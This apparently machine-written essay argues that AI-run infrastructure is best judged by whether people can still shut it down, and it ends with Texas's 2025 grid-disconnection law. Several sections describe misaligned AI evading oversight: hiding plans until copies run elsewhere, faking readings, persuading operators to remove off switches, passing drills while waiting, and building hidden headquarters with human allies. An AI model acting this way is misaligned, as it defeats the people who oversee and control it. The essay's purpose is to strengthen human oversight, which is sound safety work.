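# Human shutdown authority as the test for dangerous AI infrastructure

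## The argument for watching the off switch and not the intent

A company might let artificial intelligence (AI) systems plan its growth. On their advice, it builds factories that need few workers, then power plants to run the factories, then data centres (buildings full of computers) to run more AI. Each pays for itself, and the owners want only profit. If the planning AI instead had a goal of its own, and would act against people if it expected to win, it would recommend the same building programme, because it too could use robots, electricity and computing power. An inspector visiting the sites could not tell whether the AI was planning for the owners' profit or for its own goal.

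The proposed shutdown test is meant to avoid this difficulty by judging AI-run infrastructure on whether people can still stop it, regardless of its purpose. The test matters more as AI moves from giving advice to running equipment. *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis by the research group Forethought of how AI could speed up physical production, outlines a path from human workers directed by AI to fully autonomous robot factories.

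A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Takeover usually means that an AI or a group of AIs holds firm political control of the world, orders people about and monopolises violence. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo starts from this definition but thinks we should worry instead about the date of the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the danger lose the ability to reduce it by much. That date may come years before takeover. In one of his examples, weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy, and the profits have created so much political opposition to slowing down that it is already too late, although no AI rules anybody. Takeover preparation is the building up of machines, power or computing capacity that would let a misaligned AI act against human wishes and win.

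### The argument in steps

1. Nobody can observe the purpose behind AI-run infrastructure, because nobody can reliably read an AI's goals from its workings or its behaviour.
2. Ordinary business expansion and takeover preparation produce the same buildings.
3. People can observe whether they are still able to stop a facility.
4. Losing that ability is dangerous under either purpose.

Anyone who wants early warning of dangerous infrastructure should therefore watch people's ability to stop it. No one seems to have published the whole argument. Its steps come from several writers, most of whom were addressing other questions.

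The argument starts with Oliver Sourbut's claim in *Can't we just unplug it?* that researchers understand the inner workings of trained neural networks too poorly to detect whether the networks have goals at all, let alone which ones. Watching a network's behaviour does not solve this problem, because past good behaviour cannot guarantee what a system that nobody understands will do next.

The second step draws on two sources. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, relies on the old observation that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal, so an AI need not have a sinister aim to favour more power plants. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose pieces represent only their authors' views, claims that people will build the plants themselves. It argues that AI will never have to seize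 the grid or the financial system, because people will hand both over for the gains. For example, two investment firms might have equally good trading AIs. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, and the other acts at once. When the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes many more trades and much more money, so caution becomes a competitive disadvantage.

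*proving human fallback before ai runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reduces the third step to a practical question: could this plant or hospital run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week? Operators can answer it with a timed drill, without a theory of the AI's intent.

The fourth step has the widest support. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that badly specified objectives, human misuse and careless institutions can all produce dangerous behaviour without the machine being malevolent. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) add that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, even if no AI gains it.

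Mohseni's paper gives the step a mathematical form, in which people and an AI bargain over one unit of resources. Write *h* for the share people need in order to live as well as they did before AI. Write θ for the AI's independence, running from 0 (fully dependent on human labour and institutions) to 1 (needs nothing from people). Write γ for the loss people can inflict if bargaining breaks down, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. When γ is no larger than θ, an AI that cares nothing for people will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before only if

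*h* < 1 − θ + γ.

1 − θ is the leverage people have from being needed, and γ is the leverage they have from being able to impose costs. A working off switch is part of γ. θ reaches 1 when AI is self-sufficient, meaning it is joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots so that it needs no human work. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, disagree about when, if ever, this will happen. When θ is 1, the condition becomes *h* < γ. If AI has made resources ten times as productive in human hands, *h* is one tenth, and people must be able to deprive the AI of more than a tenth of its potential output. An off switch on one data centre out of a hundred would deprive it of far less. Mohseni assumes, and does not derive, that independence rises and γ falls as AI grows more capable.

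Chin and colleagues complicate this argument by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under that definition, people might keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without direct control over AI systems. If they are right, a society could lose the off switch and still be in control for as long as it keeps getting everything it needs. Losing the off switch would still be a serious risk, which is enough for the fourth step, but that is a weaker claim than that the power to shut AI down decides everything.

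### The six parts of shutdown authority

Shutdown authority is the working ability of people to stop a facility or system. It has six parts:

- People notice the danger.
- Somebody has the right to decide on a stop.
- A physical means of stopping exists, such as a breaker that a technician can open.
- That means works independently of the system it has to stop.
- The stop comes fast enough to matter.
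- People can bear the cost of it.

Sienicki and Sienicki arrive at a similar set from systems engineering. Their six parts are locating the dangerous process, observing its behaviour, having effective authority, isolating the components, knowing how far important functions depend on the system, and keeping independent fallback capacity. Listing location separately is sensible because software may run in several places. They discuss timing but don't list it. They also decline to turn the list into a formula. There is no common scale for weighing the speed of a shutdown against the losses it would cause, so a facility gets no overall score, and one missing part can make the other five useless.

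Regulators already treat the power to shut down a model as one part of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

### Three kinds of stop

"Switching it off" can mean telling software to stop, cutting the power to machines, or taking a facility back under human control while it runs. A site may allow one of these but not another. NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* reports that Helen Toner told Fox News no single switch will be enough, but emergency shutdowns can be placed at different layers.

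AI companies have put most of their effort into software stops. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI has an AI monitor that reads the written reasoning of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and alerts staff to signs of danger. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This safeguard depends on the monitor detecting the danger. Anthropic, another developer, tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

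A software stop can also shut down an agent without stopping what it has already started. Gulf News' opinion piece *AI's kill switch* describes an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system, where the payment may continue after the agent has been shut down. The piece also reports August 2026 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to cut network access and the links between agents and the computers running their models.

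Cutting power is cruder. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates it as technically fairly straightforward while the AI stays inside data centres, but much harder after it has spread to personal computers. The RAND study on stopping an AI worldwide treats copying from site to site as the central problem. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) sets out a ladder of six responses, which are monitoring, revoking the AI's credentials, shutting down the model, having the operator shut the building, forcing network companies to cut the building off, and disconnecting it from the grid. Grid disconnection comes last because it is the least precise and the costliest. Each response can fail in its own way. For instance, the operator may be unwilling or out of reach, and backup power may keep the computers running after the grid connection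 has gone.

Returning a facility to human control differs from shutting it down, because the facility has to keep working. In a chemical plant, emergency systems respond to pressure, temperature or gas, independently of any optimising software, and bring a unit to a safe state within seconds or tens of seconds. Running the unit by hand afterwards takes people who remember how. The Effective Altruism Forum post describes a hypothetical distillation column that an AI has helped to run for three years. Staff switch the AI off and expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes them considerably longer because alarms arrive unsorted and newer operators do not know the normal settings. According to the post, no sector-wide study has measured such decay in petrochemicals. But the companies Yokogawa and JSR have let an AI control a real chemical unit, for 35 days in a field test,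 with the independent safety layers still in place. Such a plant could keep a fully working emergency stop and still lose the ability to run without AI. The stop would then be very hard to use if a city needed what the plant makes.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

Sourbut separates the mechanics of unplugging an AI from the question of whether it would have a motive to resist. He lists six properties that make any system hard to shut down, with analogies from well outside computing. The last column below matches these properties to the parts of shutdown authority, which Sourbut does not do himself.

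| Property | How it defeats unplugging | Analogy | Part it wears away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | Flash flood | Speed |
| Imperceptibility | People miss the gain in power or the harmful aim | Coup by treachery | Noticing the danger |
| Robustness | Many separate points must fail before the system does | The internet | Physical means |
| Dependence | Removing the system damages things people value | Large bank | Bearable cost |
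| Defence | The system acts against those who try to unplug it | Army | Independence of the means |
| Expansionism | The system copies itself or grows | Invasive species | Several at once, the physical means above all |

The table has no row for the right to decide. Sourbut asks who the "we" that unplugs is, and says he leaves most of that question open. His partial answer falls under dependence. People rely on what a shutdown would destroy for their livelihood or comfort, so they have a reason to fight it. He expects dependence to cause the earliest trouble with AI, perhaps as much through emotional attachment as through economics.

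Robustness complicates the shutdown test. Software engineers treat a single point of failure as a damning flaw, and they plan for the case in which somebody pulls the power supply. Customers therefore pay for resistance to being switched off, though it could also suggest a machine preparing for conflict, and Sourbut admits that he sees no clear remedy. This ambiguity strengthens the second step of the argument, since even the most suspicious feature of a building has an innocent explanation. It also means that a strict shutdown test would flag so many ordinary data centres that it would give little help in deciding where to look first.

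### The reply to "just pull the plug"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would end humanity, answer the suggestion in *Can we just pull the plug?* on the book's website. Part of their answer is that the most powerful AIs run in corporate data centres, and companies will not readily turn off a source of revenue. They cite cases in which companies saw their AIs planning to steal their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies took nothing offline and explained each case away by saying that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or the test too contrived.

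That evidence shows that companies do not stop for weak warnings, but not that they would ignore a strong one, and some of the dismissals may have been correct. OpenAI's 30-minute rule even makes pausing the default. But pausing one agent costs little money, and the claim about revenue matters most where a stop is expensive. A MIRI essay extends that claim from companies to whole societies. After Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes in tribute. Critics warned that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. According to the essay, people could physically shut AI down, but nobody should expect them to. An inspector who checks only breakers and job descriptions would therefore pass a facility that nobody would dare to switch off.

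The other part of the website's answer is that a system smarter than people would have reason to hide its plans until it had code running elsewhere, perhaps in the data centre of a rogue state or as smaller copies on stolen computers. This is a problem for the third step of the argument, because a drill shows only that people can stop a system that lets them. Colgan and colleagues note that a capable AI could deceive or coerce the people who would order the shutdown, or feed them false readings so that nobody saw a reason to act. The hidden intentions that the first step set aside then matter again, because an AI that was waiting to act would also let every drill succeed. Physical independence helps with some of this, since software cannot fake the position of a breaker that a technician opens by hand, but it does not stop a copy in another building. The ability to stop a system is thus easier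 to observe than its purpose, but observing it protects better against accidents and dependence than against a deliberate opponent.

Each of the eight cases below tests at least one of the six parts in a real event, a law or bill, or a detailed study or debate. The cases are hand-picked, and only the OpenAI incident of July 2026 involves AI agents that broke out of their limits. They therefore show more about what a working stop requires than about how often one would fail against an AI.

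## Industry that needs no people: the debate over self-sufficient AI

Data centres depend on many people who don't control their off switches. Miners dig the quartz that goes into chips, technicians keep the chip plants running, and line workers repair the grid. If they all stopped work, the computers would eventually stop too. In 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes for Understanding AI, debated how long AI will depend on human workers. Cotra thinks AI will probably be able to do without people within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

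### What self-sufficiency requires

In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) calls AIs self-sufficient if they could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She prefers this milestone to "artificial general intelligence", which is defined so loosely that people can argue about whether it has already arrived.

The milestone is demanding. Just to stay switched on, the AIs would have to maintain and eventually replace the power equipment and the buildings around their chips. They could grow at first by writing more efficient code, which would let them fit more copies onto the same hardware. To grow further, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. As materials ran short, they would have to invent substitutes.

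The definition covers both what AI is able to do and what companies have deployed. If an AI could run a power plant by operating robots, but people still run the plant, the AI may not survive without them. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the ability exists, partly because AI companies could take over the work of slow suppliers. Deployment is the more useful half of the definition for the shutdown test, because an inspector can count a power plant's workers but cannot see how an AI would manage without them.

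Cotra thinks AIs could take over before they become self-sufficient. AIs that still needed human labour would destroy their own support by killing everyone, but they might rule the world while coerced or manipulated people kept the power on. Dependence on human labour is therefore better protection against extinction than against takeover.

### Why the dates differ by decades

Cotra says self-sufficient AI might exist within five years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

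They disagree mostly about robot bodies. Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots that drove at four miles an hour. He wrote that such robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee cannot point to any missing breakthrough. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held them back. He thinks going from a fully capable humanoid prototype to the hundred million or more robots needed would take 10 to 20 years, and he does not think anyone has that prototype. Human hands have dense touch sensors and fine control. Human bodies also work for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would be too expensive to use.

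Cotra replies that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that the robots are not very useful mainly because their software is poor. If so, better AI would suddenly make a large and growing stock of machines useful. She also sees a route without humanoid robots, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory work and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She thinks a very low probability for this is hard to justify, while Lee thinks it could take decades.

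Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because it will be profitable. Failing that, she expects AI to become good enough at learning by trial and error to rediscover it.

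Lee is less sure about the profit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, would save on wages by replacing its staff, but he guesses that it has already automated most of the routine work. Cotra thinks the larger gain would come from building more plants, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but he doubts that robots would remove the bottleneck if the scarce input is expertise.

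Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the supply chain behind the chips, which includes thousands of components whose production nobody has much incentive to automate. Cotra pointed to general-purpose robotics in response. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text, and she expects physical skills to develop similarly. Lee replied that the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If the economy needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that the robot can't.

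Starship's experience delivering lunches is a weak guide to automating chip plants, which are controlled buildings with far more money at stake, but a better guide to automating work in mines, on telephone poles and in crawl spaces. Full self-sufficiency arrives only when machines can do every necessary job, so its timing depends on the parts of the economy that are slowest to automate, which supports Lee's argument. But Cotra expects weaker milestones, such as how few people an AI population would need, to matter more for policy. Her case for rapid automation of the profitable parts of the economy is directly relevant to those milestones.

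Both named evidence that would change their minds. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoid robots made each year, and whether general-purpose robotics software keeps improving. Most of all, she wants a map of which jobs people and machines do in making chips and electricity. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. He expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs and leave a person to do the rest, so he would treat a boom in robots that can directly replace a person as the warning. Even robots with clumsy hands would count if they were cheap and reliable, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs.

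### Human work as a way to stop AI

Workers can stop a machine by not maintaining it. This gives people leverage over AI that nobody had to design and that does not depend on software. Mohseni's bargaining model represents this leverage, which comes from being needed, as 1 − θ.

A mass refusal to work would be a poor way to stop an AI in an emergency. The computers would keep running until something broke that only a person could fix. A worldwide refusal would need millions of people to agree, and those who keep the grid running for data centres also keep it running for hospitals. An AI's dependence on human work does more to limit how far it could go against people's wishes than to help people stop it quickly.

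Cotra proposes measuring this limit by asking how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. She guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people, and she wants somebody to track the number over time. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) would be a partial start. It uses public data to build a graph of the organisations involved, from chip makers and the workers who label data to the users of finished products. Such a graph can show which firms rely on which others, but it does not count the people whose labour each firm could not replace.

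The number of essential workers matters because a small workforce is easier to control. Suppose an AI, or a company acting on its advice, offered each essential worker $1 million a year to stay at their post. This would cost $20 trillion a year for 20 million workers, but only $1 billion for 1,000, which a large company could pay. Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors become very important in takeover scenarios. But a small group could organise a strike more easily, and if its members were irreplaceable, each would hold a veto.

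Whether workers are irreplaceable depends on their expertise, which AI may replace before it replaces their manual labor. Cotra describes an AI population sustained by a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI can tell them what to do. Lee thinks an arrangement like this might be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he believes it would take tens of millions of people and hopes that they would refuse. An engineer who walks out of a chip plant today takes years of knowledge with her, while anyone who can do manual work could replace a worker with an earpiece. Workers could therefore lose much of their leverage even if their number stayed the same, so counting them is not enough to measure it.

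### Critch's production web

Humans could also lose control of industry without any AI planning it. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described how in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post made up largely of short stories about the future.

The main story begins with "management assistant" software that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies prefer to trade with each other because they negotiate faster. Eventually firms in materials, construction, property, utilities and robotic manufacturing meet all of one another's needs and form a "production web" that needs no outside input. Companies lay people off on generous terms, and goods are very cheap.

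Governments audit the companies but learn little, because the companies have stopped using banks and leave no records that people can follow. Lawyers cannot show harm to consumers, who are doing very well. Even the companies' board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people understand that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can no longer stop them.

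Critch then changes the details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand better reports. But countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom until the stricter countries give way. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments do nothing because they find no way to do it short of civil war with the companies and everyone who depends on them.

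The outcome is the same each time because, Critch argues, competition drives it no matter who takes each step. He compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Similarly, if one company in a production web were shut down, its rivals would take over its business. Stopping the web would require shutting down all of the companies, and nobody could bear the consequences of that.

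Critch and Russell (2023) are franker about that cost in the version they published in *TASRA*. In its best ending, people manage to organise a shutdown and then live through decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. They compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees. They also cite the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares within minutes. People later reversed that damage. The crash is evidence that automated firms can jointly cause harm that none of them intended, but not that people would be unable to recover from it.

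The stories are less convincing about how everyone dies. If each firm's software really served its shareholders, it would have a strong reason to warn them before the air ran out, because they would die too. A board might tell its software to stop consulting it because consultation slowed the company down, and every rival board might do the same. This could explain how people lose oversight, but the software would have to fail in some further way to keep destroying what its owners need to live. The shutdown test does not depend on everyone dying, because it would be bad enough if people came to rely on industries they could no longer stop without serious harm to themselves.

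### Karnofsky's AI headquarters

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky starts from the opposite assumption, that AIs do coordinate against humanity. He leaves their reasons for another essay and asks whether they could win without being smarter than people.

His answer assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for one year. These figures are illustrative, but the number of copies is why he compares the AIs to a hostile population and not to a single machine.

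Such a population would still be vulnerable if most of its servers were in a few places that people could attack or switch off. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. They could recruit human allies with threats, lies or honest promises of better treatment later, and have those allies rent servers and buy land. The property would officially belong to people, so the authorities would find it hard to detect the danger. Alternatively, the AIs could exploit security holes in the servers of the company that runs them, and use the computers for their own ends while the company's screens showed them working to make money. They could also make a deal with a government. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and allies, people would hesitate to attack it, as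 they do with many small countries today.

Karnofsky also considers a world that deliberately runs very few human-level AIs. In that world, a single escaped AI could make a few copies of itself and find a few human allies. To outsiders, the operation might look like a group of people renting servers to trade shares.

The shutdown test is harder to apply to a secret headquarters than to a production web, because inspectors could visit the well-known companies that make up the web but would not have the headquarters on their list. Until AI became self-sufficient, however, the headquarters would still need chips, spare parts and electricity from the ordinary economy. Human allies could buy these things, but a large enough operation would leave invoices that could reveal it.

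### Can anyone read the purpose of a building?

The argument for the shutdown test starts from the claim that nobody can observe the purpose behind AI-run infrastructure, which is too strong if taken literally. Evidence that turns up more often in takeover preparation than in ordinary business should raise an inspector's estimate that a takeover is being prepared. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under takeover preparation than under ordinary business.

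Take an invented case in which one large AI-run site in every thousand is takeover preparation, so the prior odds are 1 to 999.

| How likely the evidence is under takeover preparation, compared with ordinary business | New odds | Probability of takeover preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 3 times as likely | 3 to 999 | About 0.3% |
| 100 times as likely | 100 to 999 | About 9% |

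A new robot factory that pays for itself belongs in the top row, so it does not change the odds that a site is dangerous. Even evidence from the bottom row would leave about ten ordinary businesses under suspicion for every dangerous site, which gives each suspected site about a 9% chance of being dangerous. That would justify a much closer look, but not demolition.

Several weak signs can add up. Six independent signs, each three times as likely under takeover preparation as without it, would multiply the odds by 729 and raise the probability to about 42%. But such signs are seldom independent. A company that hides its plans is also likely to turn visitors away, so an inspector who treated secrecy and refusal as separate signs would count much of the same evidence twice.

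The result also depends heavily on the starting odds, which nobody knows because there is no record of confirmed cases. If one site in ten were being used to prepare a takeover, a single sign three times as likely at those sites as at others would raise the probability to 25%. Two inspectors who assumed different starting odds could agree on all the evidence and still reach very different conclusions.

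Planned Obsolescence suggests watching for the steps towards self-sufficiency that an AI attempting takeover would take. Most of those steps also make commercial sense, so the useful signs of a takeover attempt would be steps that hurt an ordinary company's business.

**Unprofitable redundancy.** A firm seeking profit should stop buying spare generators and duplicate control rooms when the extra reliability costs more than it earns. An outsider would struggle to identify that point, because companies that expect fast growth build ahead of demand, and some customers pay a great deal to avoid interruptions. A careful AI would recommend only as much spare equipment as a cautious engineer would. It might find plenty of redundancy that pays for itself, such as a power plant at the data centre.

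Companies routinely hide chip designs and trading strategies from rivals. They have much less reason to hide things from their own directors, so false records inside a company would be better evidence of danger than secrecy towards outsiders. But a manager who was stealing could also falsify records, and an inspector would find only the badly faked ones.

**Stockpiles.** In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that states expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand to keep some computing power unmonitored. Companies might also stockpile chips because TSMC cannot make enough. Just as governments prepared to act, stockpiling for reasons unrelated to an AI takeover would therefore become more common, so a stockpile would be a weaker sign of one.

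States may refuse to admit inspectors to sensitive military sites whether or not they have anything forbidden there, as Barnett also notes. He suggests satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and supply-chain records as partial substitutes for a visit.

Governments could make refusing inspection a stronger sign of danger by fining it heavily. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 15% of dangerous sites and 5% of ordinary ones turn inspectors away, so refusal is three times as likely at a dangerous site. If fines cut refusals at ordinary sites to 0.15% and changed nothing at dangerous ones, refusal would be a hundred times as likely at a dangerous site. But a careful AI would read the law and let the inspectors in. It would also avoid showing any other sign that inspectors announce in advance. Checking for such signs is still worthwhile because it would catch careless AIs,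 but a clean report would provide very little information about careful ones.

So outsiders can learn something about purpose, but their evidence will usually be too weak to act on, and weakest about the AI that people have most reason to fear. That is reason enough to look for a test that does not depend on purpose.

### The AI that leaves the switch alone

The most serious objection to the shutdown test is that a patient AI would pass it. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while their numbers and power grow, much as a population planning a revolution avoids isolated attacks that are bound to fail. Such an AI has no reason to interfere with the off switch. Meanwhile, people would build more factories and data centres on the AI's advice, until switching off any one site made no difference.

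The AI could also win over the people who control the off switch. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a prediction by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that self-preserving agents will persuade their overseers never to deactivate them, or convince them that an easily accessible off switch is a needless liability. The liability argument would be effective because it is partly true, since people do press switches by mistake and saboteurs can press them too. An owner could remove the switch on what looked like sound engineering advice, without realizing that the AI giving the advice had an interest in staying on.

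A misaligned AI could often gain protection from shutdown by doing its job well, without having to persuade anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a process in which AI-managed operations move so fast that companies need still more AI to keep up. Eventually nobody can remove the AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking their collapse.

Defenders of the test can reply that it should cover how the dependence between people and AI is changing, as well as whether people can shut AI down today. Inspectors would ask how many people the AI industry still needs, how long a hospital or a power plant can run without AI in a timed drill, and whether both numbers are falling. This improves the test, because an AI cannot carry out a plan to become indispensable without increasing people's dependence on it.

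Inspectors should measure whether people are losing alternatives to AI, rather than how much they use it, because a society could use a great deal of AI and still be able to replace it. For example, a hospital that doubles its use of AI but still passes its drill has kept its ability to replace it. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that handing decisions to AI does not in itself amount to permanent disempowerment, since people may keep real decision rights and other ways of getting the work done.

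A trend also has to be judged against a limit. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control does not prove that control is inadequate, because the remaining margin may still be large. A constant gap may already be unsafe. Barnett thinks no reliable indicator will precede the point of no return, so he concludes that governments should act early. He considers societal dependence difficult to reverse, but he would make restraint less burdensome by letting people keep using existing AI systems that are not dangerous while stopping the development of more powerful ones.

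The trend may be hardest to judge as automation nears completion. Planned Obsolescence predicts an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody knows how replaceable those people are. On Lee's path, the people doing the last 1% of the work could still stop everything. That power might seem secure for years, then disappear quickly once good humanoid robots went on sale.

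Tracking dependence therefore answers part of the objection. It works against an AI that waits for the whole economy to need it, provided that governments set a limit in advance and enforce it while AI is still profitable and apparently harmless. Critch's stories suggest that enforcement would be hard, since a country that insisted on keeping human alternatives would lose business to countries that did not. Tracking is much less effective against a hidden headquarters, which would not appear in the statistics, or against operators who have secretly changed sides. Rotating the people who control the switch, and choosing some who do not work with the AI every day, would make them harder to win over. No drill could show that these measures had worked, because an operator who has changed sides can still open the breaker when an inspector is watching.

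## Disconnecting data centres from the grid: the Texas law of 2025

Until AI can do without people, its computers need electricity that people deliver. A data centre that buys power from the public grid has an off switch outside the site, where the utility connects it. In June 2025, Texas enacted *S.B. No. 6*, usually called Senate Bill 6 or SB 6, which requires many new sites to have such a switch for use in emergencies.

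Lawmakers were worried about blackouts, not AI. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) gives growth in demand as the reason for the act. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, expected 130 to 150 gigawatts of new demand by 2030, compared with a peak of 86 gigawatts in 2024. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the act could prevent a repeat of Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, when millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running.

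### Three powers over large electricity users

**Disconnection during firm load shed.** Firm load shed is the deliberate disconnection of customers to keep the rest of the grid running. ERCOT, the grid operator, orders it when supply falls so far short of demand that the whole grid might fail, and each utility then disconnects its share of customers. SB 6 requires utilities to have a plan for including large new customers in these cuts, and to install the necessary equipment before connecting them. The utility must coordinate the cut with the customer where it can, but does not need the customer's consent. Slides from the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025), the state's electricity regulator, list "remote curtailment equipment" among the act's requirements, so a utility should not have to send anyone to the site.

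This power covers customers that connected after 31 December 2025 at transmission voltage, the high voltage used for long-distance lines. It exempts critical natural gas facilities and industrial sites where a power cut would endanger life. The act sets no minimum customer size for this power. The threshold of 75 megawatts (MW) given in Utility Dive's report on the signing, about the average demand of 60,000 American homes, applies to the two powers below, and the commission may lower it. A 75 MW campus would normally meet the voltage condition for this power anyway.

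**Orders to use backup generation.** ERCOT may also have the utility order a large customer with its own generators either to run them or to cut its demand, but only after ERCOT has used every reserve it can buy except those that keep the grid's frequency steady. In the law firm Butler Snow's reading, set out in *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, this covers data centres that draw straight from the grid as well as those behind a power plant's meter. The order applies only to customers whose backup generators can serve at least half of the site's demand and cannot send power to the grid. An operator can comply by running its generators, without switching off any computers.

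If an existing power plant starts selling its electricity to a data centre next door, the grid loses that supply. SB 6 therefore requires the plant's owner to notify ERCOT before the plant and a large new data centre share a meter, an arrangement known as net metering. ERCOT has 120 days to study the effects, and the commission then has 60 days to approve the plan, reject it or attach conditions, such as requiring the data centre to cut its demand in an emergency. If the commission misses its deadline, the plan counts as approved. The procedure applies only to plants that had registered with ERCOT as stand-alone generators by 1 September 2025, so a company that builds a new plant for its own data centre is exempt.

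The act also sets up a voluntary scheme that pays customers of at least 75 MW to reduce demand at 24 hours' notice. Because joining is voluntary, the scheme gives people no power to stop a data centre whose operator refuses.

The commission turned these provisions into rules during 2026. The Texas Register (2026) published the rule on data centres beside existing plants in April. *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, reports that the standard conditions require these data centres to be able to cut all their demand, without compensation, within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction from ERCOT.

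In July the commission approved "ride-through" rules, which require data centres to stay connected during brief disturbances in voltage or frequency, because the grid can become unstable if many large sites switch to their batteries at the same moment (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers*). Data centres must still disconnect when ordered. In September the commission adopted general standards for connecting large customers. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) describes these as weaker than the March draft, because the commission dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers longer to meet their deadlines. Neither change affects the disconnection powers.

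### The order on the Goodnight data centre

Crusoe, a developer of AI data centres, planned two of them behind the meter of the 265.5 MW Goodnight wind farm in the Texas Panhandle. In January 2026, Crusoe and the wind farm's owner applied for approval of the second data centre, a 260 MW project Crusoe was developing with Google. In April, while that application was pending, the commission required the 265 MW first data centre to be able to cut 265.5 MW of demand within 30 minutes. ERCOT recommended the same requirement for the second, for a total of 525.5 MW.

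The applicants objected that ERCOT was counting the wind farm twice. In their view, the act allowed the commission only to make up for the electricity the grid would lose from the wind farm. ERCOT replied that, under that reading, companies could put a huge data centre beside a token power plant and protect most of the data centre's demand from being cut in an emergency.

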